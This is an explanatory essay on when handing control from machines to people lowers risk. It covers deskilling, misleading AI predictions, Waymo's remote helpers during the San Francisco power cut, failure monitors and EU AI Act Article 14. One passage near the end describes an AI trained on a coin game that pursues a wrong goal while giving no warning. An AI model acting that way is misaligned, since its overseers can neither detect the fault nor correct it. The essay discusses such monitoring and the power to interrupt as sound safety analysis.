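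But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for those months, so something else may have changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found an adenoma in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. If AI helps doctors find polyps, as trials generally show, the low figure suggests that the patients or the working conditions differed, though some loss of skill could also explain it. The study by itself isn't strong evidence that AI caused the drop, but it is a good reason to run a trial with a comparison group of doctors who never get AI.

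### When a wrong answer misleads the person

People who check a machine's answers face a different problem from people who take over control. They may still have all their skills but make mistakes because they have seen the machine's answer. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and the resilience engineer David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. They describe the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

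Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They sometimes had no AI help, and at other times saw a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting important readings, or both. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The loss can exceed 100% because performance is measured as the difference between ratings of emergency patients and ratings of other patients. For example, if nurses without AI rate emergency patients three points higher than the others, a 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 120% loss changes it to −0.6, which means the nurses are more worried about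 the patients who are not emergencies.

The program struggled with some cases that nurses found easy by themselves. When the screen showed a misleading prediction, nurses got these cases wrong too, even though they should have been an ideal fallback for the program here. The notes about important readings didn't significantly change the effect of the predictions. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think the participants were lazy or had left the decision to the AI.

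The tool could still be worth having if it was usually right. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the average gain of 60% and loss of 108% would cancel out when about 64% of predictions were good. But that average wouldn't show the emergencies that nurses missed because of the tool. Nearly all the participants were students judging records rather than patients at the bedside, so experienced nurses may be harder to mislead, though the researchers say that, across their studies, years of experience didn't reliably predict who would recover from an AI mistake.

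### When many machines need help at once

Remote helpers for driverless taxis are an unusual fallback because they don't watch the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer questions from the cars, which can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised American team could move a stopped car remotely.

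On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as people should, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to its state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

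The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and were counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, someone had to retrieve it. Some cars must have stopped more than once, so the number of taxis involved was smaller than the number of stops, although city officials and some news reports have described more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Waymo also says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

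Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most of them could apparently handle the junctions. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one of them was on hold for 53 minutes (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

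Seventy helpers can be plenty on an ordinary day and far too few in a power cut. Suppose each of $n$ cars needs help a fraction $p$ of the time, and the correlation between any two cars' needs is $\rho$. The average number needing help at once is $np$, and the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}$$

If 3,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, an average of 30 need it at once. If the cars' needs are unrelated, the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 5.4, so 70 helpers are more than seven standard deviations above the average and will practically never run out. If the correlation $\rho$ between any two cars' needs is only 0.01, $\sigma$ rises to about 30, and 70 helpers are just 1.3 standard deviations above the average. Years of ordinary operation may not reveal this correlation, because it comes mostly from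 a few days when many cars need help at once.

Once requests arrive faster than helpers can answer them, the delay keeps growing. If helpers can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 150, 500 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car will wait five minutes. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, which can create more requests. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other. A helper who deals with each car separately may not realise that one has to move before another can.

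Waymo has since changed how its cars use helpers. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars ask for help less often. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager says that in a regional power cut, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but at a hearing in March it couldn't say how many extra staff it had.

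The main remedy was therefore to make the cars depend less on people. That is probably sensible for dark signals, given how many the cars crossed successfully, but it removes a check that might have caught an occasional mistake. How often it would have done so is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to reveal how often their helpers step in. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how close a company comes to running out of helpers on a normal day.

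Regulators have responded too. A state law required companies to have, by July 2026, a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. In a filing by SFMTA, the city's transport agency, San Francisco agencies asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. The formula supports them, because a company that doubles its fleet needs about twice as many helpers if requests for help have a shared cause, though fewer than that if they are independent. The California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, after asking the company for its procedures in major disruptions (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

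A fix for power cuts doesn't cover other problems that can stop many cars at once. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday (Popa (2026), *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had followed the forecast and taken some cars off the road beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026)). Fewer cars on the road means fewer that can need help at once, whatever the cause.

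### What helps people take over

Practice can partly prevent several of these losses. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, practice at controlling a system made people better at watching it, and drivers who had already taken over once did so faster the next time. Both results support Bainbridge's call for regular practice at manual control.

Giving people part of the work also helps. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft and did a separate monitoring task. They responded faster to the monitoring task when the computer found the targets but left weapon release to them than when it did everything. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. But Onnasch and colleagues found no level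 that gave the benefits of automation without any of the drawbacks. Leaving decisions to people can also make results worse in ordinary conditions, as it did when clinicians overruled the formulas that Dawes, Faust and Meehl studied.

Early warnings have produced some of the clearest improvements. In a 2015 simulator study, Brian Mok and colleagues switched off the automation two, five or eight seconds before a hazard. Few drivers with two seconds got past it safely, but most with five or eight did. Remo van der Heiden and colleagues found in 2017 that drivers who got an alert well before the request to take over looked at the road more and put their other task aside sooner. These results don't contradict Merat's, because five seconds may be enough to avoid one obstacle even if drivers need 40 to steer steadily.

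A machine can give an early warning only if it can predict that it will need help. A car can calculate minutes ahead when its approved stretch of motorway will end, and a company can follow a storm forecast. But a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane can't warn anybody before it drives in.

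## When handing control to a person lowers the risk

False alarms can make handovers harmful even when the person copes better than the machine in unfamiliar conditions, as in the earlier driving example. Whether a handover helps depends on the person, the accuracy of the warning and the harm each error does.

### A rule for handing over

A machine should hand over when

$$L_M(w) > L_P(w) + K$$

$w$ is the warning, $L_M(w)$ is the average loss if the machine stays in control after that warning, and $L_P(w)$ is the average loss if a person takes over. $K$ is the loss from the handover itself, such as from a few seconds of poor steering. Both averages include false alarms because nobody can tell at the time which warnings are real.

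Take an invented case of 1,000 decisions, one of them in conditions unfamiliar to the machine, and set $K$ to zero for now.

| Chance of error | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 999 familiar decisions | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 unfamiliar decision | 20% | 10% |

The machine alone makes an average of 0.999 errors in the familiar decisions and 0.2 in the unfamiliar one, or about 1.20 in total. A person making all the decisions would average about ten errors.

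With a warning that catches 70% of unfamiliar cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of familiar ones, the expected errors in the unfamiliar decision fall from 0.2 to $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.13$. But the warning also gives about ten false alarms, and in those decisions the person errs ten times as often as the machine would, which raises the expected errors in the familiar decisions to 1.09. The total rises from 1.20 to 1.22, so the handovers do slightly more harm than good, even though the person errs half as often as the machine in the unfamiliar case.

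In this example, only about one warning in 15 is real, and handing over control would lower the risk only if at least one in 12 were. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about two warnings in five are real and the total falls to 1.14. Handing over lowers the risk only when the false-alarm rate is below roughly 0.8%.

These figures assume that the person performs as well after a takeover as at any other time. If taking over unprepared raises their error rate in unfamiliar cases to 25%, they make more errors than the machine in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and even a perfect warning can't make the handover worthwhile.

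Errors in unfamiliar conditions may also do more harm. In the last column of the next table, an error in the unfamiliar decision counts ten times as much as any other error.

| | Expected errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Handover, 1% false alarms | 1.22 | 2.39 |
| Handover, 0.1% false alarms | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Cold takeover, 1% false alarms | 1.32 | 3.44 |
| Cold takeover, 0.1% false alarms | 1.24 | 3.36 |

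With 1% false alarms, handing over starts to lower the risk once an error in the unfamiliar case is about 1.3 times as harmful as an ordinary one. So a modest difference in harm can justify handing over on a fairly poor warning. It can't justify a cold takeover, which gets worse as the stakes rise. A false alarm can also do more harm than the unfamiliar condition would have done. At motorway speed, for example, it may cause a serious crash when the condition itself would only have led to a scraped bumper.

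Even a perfect warning would reduce errors only from 1.20 to 1.10, because the machine makes five-sixths of its errors in familiar conditions. Engineers could achieve the same reduction by cutting the machine's error rate in those conditions by a tenth.

### How well machines recognise unfamiliar conditions

A detector scores how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one (50% for a detector that guesses).

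A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, so researchers also report the error rate at a fixed threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test for control tasks, sets the threshold to catch 95% of changed conditions and counts how many normal ones trigger an alarm. Some image researchers instead set it to accept 95% of familiar pictures and count how many unfamiliar ones are wrongly accepted. Both measures are called FPR95, so figures from different tests aren't always comparable.

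On four standard sets of unfamiliar photographs, a detector in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had an AUROC of 96% and an average error rate of 17%, ranging from under 3% to 24% across the sets. Newer tests are harder. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that most detectors had error rates above 30% at a stricter 99% setting, even on pictures meant to be easy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its unfamiliar pictures from a standard collection of test photographs, and no combination of model and detector had an error rate below 64.4%.

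The model that did best on older test sets had an error rate of 21.2% on them and 65.0% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The rate is higher because the new set's unfamiliar inputs differ more subtly from familiar ones, not because detectors have become worse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates plainly foreign inputs from near misses, such as an unseen breed of dog, and from fine distinctions, such as two diseases that look alike. Fine distinctions are common in medicine, and they are the cases where a doctor would most like a warning.

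There is less evidence on control tasks. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on nine kinds of change, and even the best detector still had a high false-alarm rate on the hard ones. Robot researchers often look for signs that the robot is failing instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, while a general model judges from video whether the robot is making progress on the task. Engineers can build Sentinel from examples of successful attempts and a description of the task.

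The best recent failure monitors work very well on some tasks and less well on others. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal signals of π0.5, the household-robot model. It caught 99% of failures on four tasks, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. On two other tasks, the best monitors caught 8 of 11 failures and 8 of 14. The task with 14 failures involved cups, and the monitor caught all six failures with the second cup but missed all four with the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Monitors are also trained on data, so they too can encounter unfamiliar conditions.

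Whether a 3% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how often things go wrong. If a robot fails in one attempt out of five, nearly nine in ten alarms from such a monitor are real. In the invented case, where one decision in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a warning with the same rates would raise total errors from 1.20 to 1.37. A machine that fails less often therefore needs a warning with a lower false-alarm rate.

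A correct alarm is useless if nobody can act on it. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites one experiment in which alarms came too late or led to needless intervention, and another in which researchers predicted a robot's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably helped. Its own analysis of what happens after an alert also identifies recovery as the limiting step.

### When a person has the last word

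In many workplaces, a person sees every recommendation and decides whether to follow it, rather than waiting for an alarm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' $g$, a difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

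Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly too demanding because it uses the higher of two noisy scores, but the result depended strongly on which was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone ($g = -0.54$).

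Two tasks from a single experiment show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person's and the AI's errors on the hotel reviews were unrelated, at least one of them was right about 88% of the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. People apparently couldn't tell which cases to leave to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

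The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so a person's final say presumably now lowers accuracy on more tasks. In over 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision on every case. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, which is closer to a handover. Their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

Most of these experiments tested the AI on cases like those in its training data, which flatters it. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, set out to correct this. They trained simple models to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, using only defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and then tested them on younger ones too. Another model learned to guess people's professions from long biographies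 and was also tested on short ones. About 1,300 online workers took part in each task, with different amounts of help from the AI. Those with no help scored as follows:

| Accuracy, familiar → shifted cases | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% → 55.9% | 68.4% → 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% → 54.5% | 65.5% → 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% → 68.4% | 84.1% → 76.6% |

The shift removed most of the AI's lead on the first two tasks and more than half of it on the third. People with the AI's help came closer to matching the AI alone on the shifted cases than on familiar ones, but they did not significantly outperform it in any task. Liu and colleagues had chosen the age and length limits to make the AI's accuracy fall as far as possible, so the test favoured finding a human advantage.

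The participants were not judges, and on young defendants both they and the AI were only slightly better than chance, so there was little skill to combine. The models were also far simpler than today's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person will compensate whenever a machine's accuracy falls.

People and AI seem to combine well when they answer separately and someone pools their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors. Answering separately also avoids the problem that Morey, Rayo and Woods found in nurses, whose judgement changed after they saw a misleading prediction. But pooling takes time and requires several opinions, so it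 is better suited to a puzzling diagnosis than to an emergency like a skidding car.

### Stopping, second machines and machines that back up people

A person is only one possible fallback, and the rule applies to the others too. A safe stop avoids the person's errors, but stopping can do harm of its own. In the invented case with 1% false alarms, stopping at every warning is better than carrying on if one stop does less than about 1.4% as much harm as an error. With 0.1% false alarms, the limit is about 8%. A pause on a quiet street or in a batch process may easily fall below that limit.

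A stop can also go wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the crash, so it ran the wrong safety routine. San Francisco's power cut also showed that stops that are harmless one at a time can block ambulances when hundreds of cars stop at once. Keeping a machine out of conditions it handles badly avoids the need for either a stop or a handover. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did this when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

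A second, independent machine can check the first without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. If each machine chooses wrongly between two actions 20% of the time in some unfamiliar condition, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 80% of the cases where the first is wrong.

It is hard to build systems whose errors are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one widely used test, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A person who is a worse controller than a second model may still be a more useful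 check, if the person's errors are different from the first model's.

The strongest results come from the reverse arrangement, in which the person is in control and the machine steps in. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, found that cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often than similar cars without it. The reduction was about 27% for cars that only warned the driver, so much of the benefit came from the machine braking by itself instead of leaving the response to a person.

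The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if the pilot does nothing until almost the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. By 2021 it had saved at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016 and was diving toward the ground.

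These systems satisfy the rule unusually well. They intervene only when the person is very likely to crash, so false alarms are rare, and the machine needs no time to work out what is going on. But they do one simple thing in conditions their designers foresaw, so they don't show that machines cope with surprises. The same institute found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but made no detectable difference on unlit roads at night.

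A machine can back up another machine in the same way. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its software was driving and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had set up the car so that Volvo's original emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was in control. In most of the simulations Volvo later ran, that braking avoided the collision.

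### Authority that doesn't depend on skill

Accountability would be one reason to keep people in charge even if machines adapted better to everything. A patient harmed by a bad decision can question a doctor, complain to a regulator or sue. Somebody has to be able to explain the decision and change the practice that led to it.

But accountability doesn't require a person on standby, and giving someone that role can put the blame on the wrong party. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged its safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. If a company chose the software, the staffing and the warning time, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible.

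The other reason is that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it had not learned the goal its trainers intended.

The handover rule is little help with this problem. A system that is competently doing the wrong thing may detect nothing unusual and give no warning, and its past error rate won't reveal the fault if the wrong goal and the intended one had always coincided. A more adaptable system is worse in this respect, because it will pursue the wrong goal successfully in more situations. People therefore need to be able to interrupt the system on their own initiative. They can do this without being better at the task, as long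 as they can recognise a result they didn't want, which gets harder as the task gets more technical.

People who can interrupt a system will sometimes stop it when it is right, just as clinicians too often overruled the formulas that Dawes, Faust and Meehl studied. A hospital can limit these mistakes by deciding what a system may do, auditing its results and keeping the power to switch it off, without asking a tired doctor to second-guess every dose.

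### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law treats human oversight as a requirement in its own right. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
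- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the new dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt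 unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. These have their own safety laws, and the authorities only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new AI rules under those laws. Article 14 therefore will not directly cover much of the equipment that raises worries about people taking over control.

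The list addresses Bainbridge's concerns better than most rules do, since it mentions over-reliance and requires a safe state to stop in. But it covers what overseers are able to do and sets no test of whether their interventions reduce errors. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check compliance. The technical standards that would normally settle this are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, and it covers how companies manage quality.
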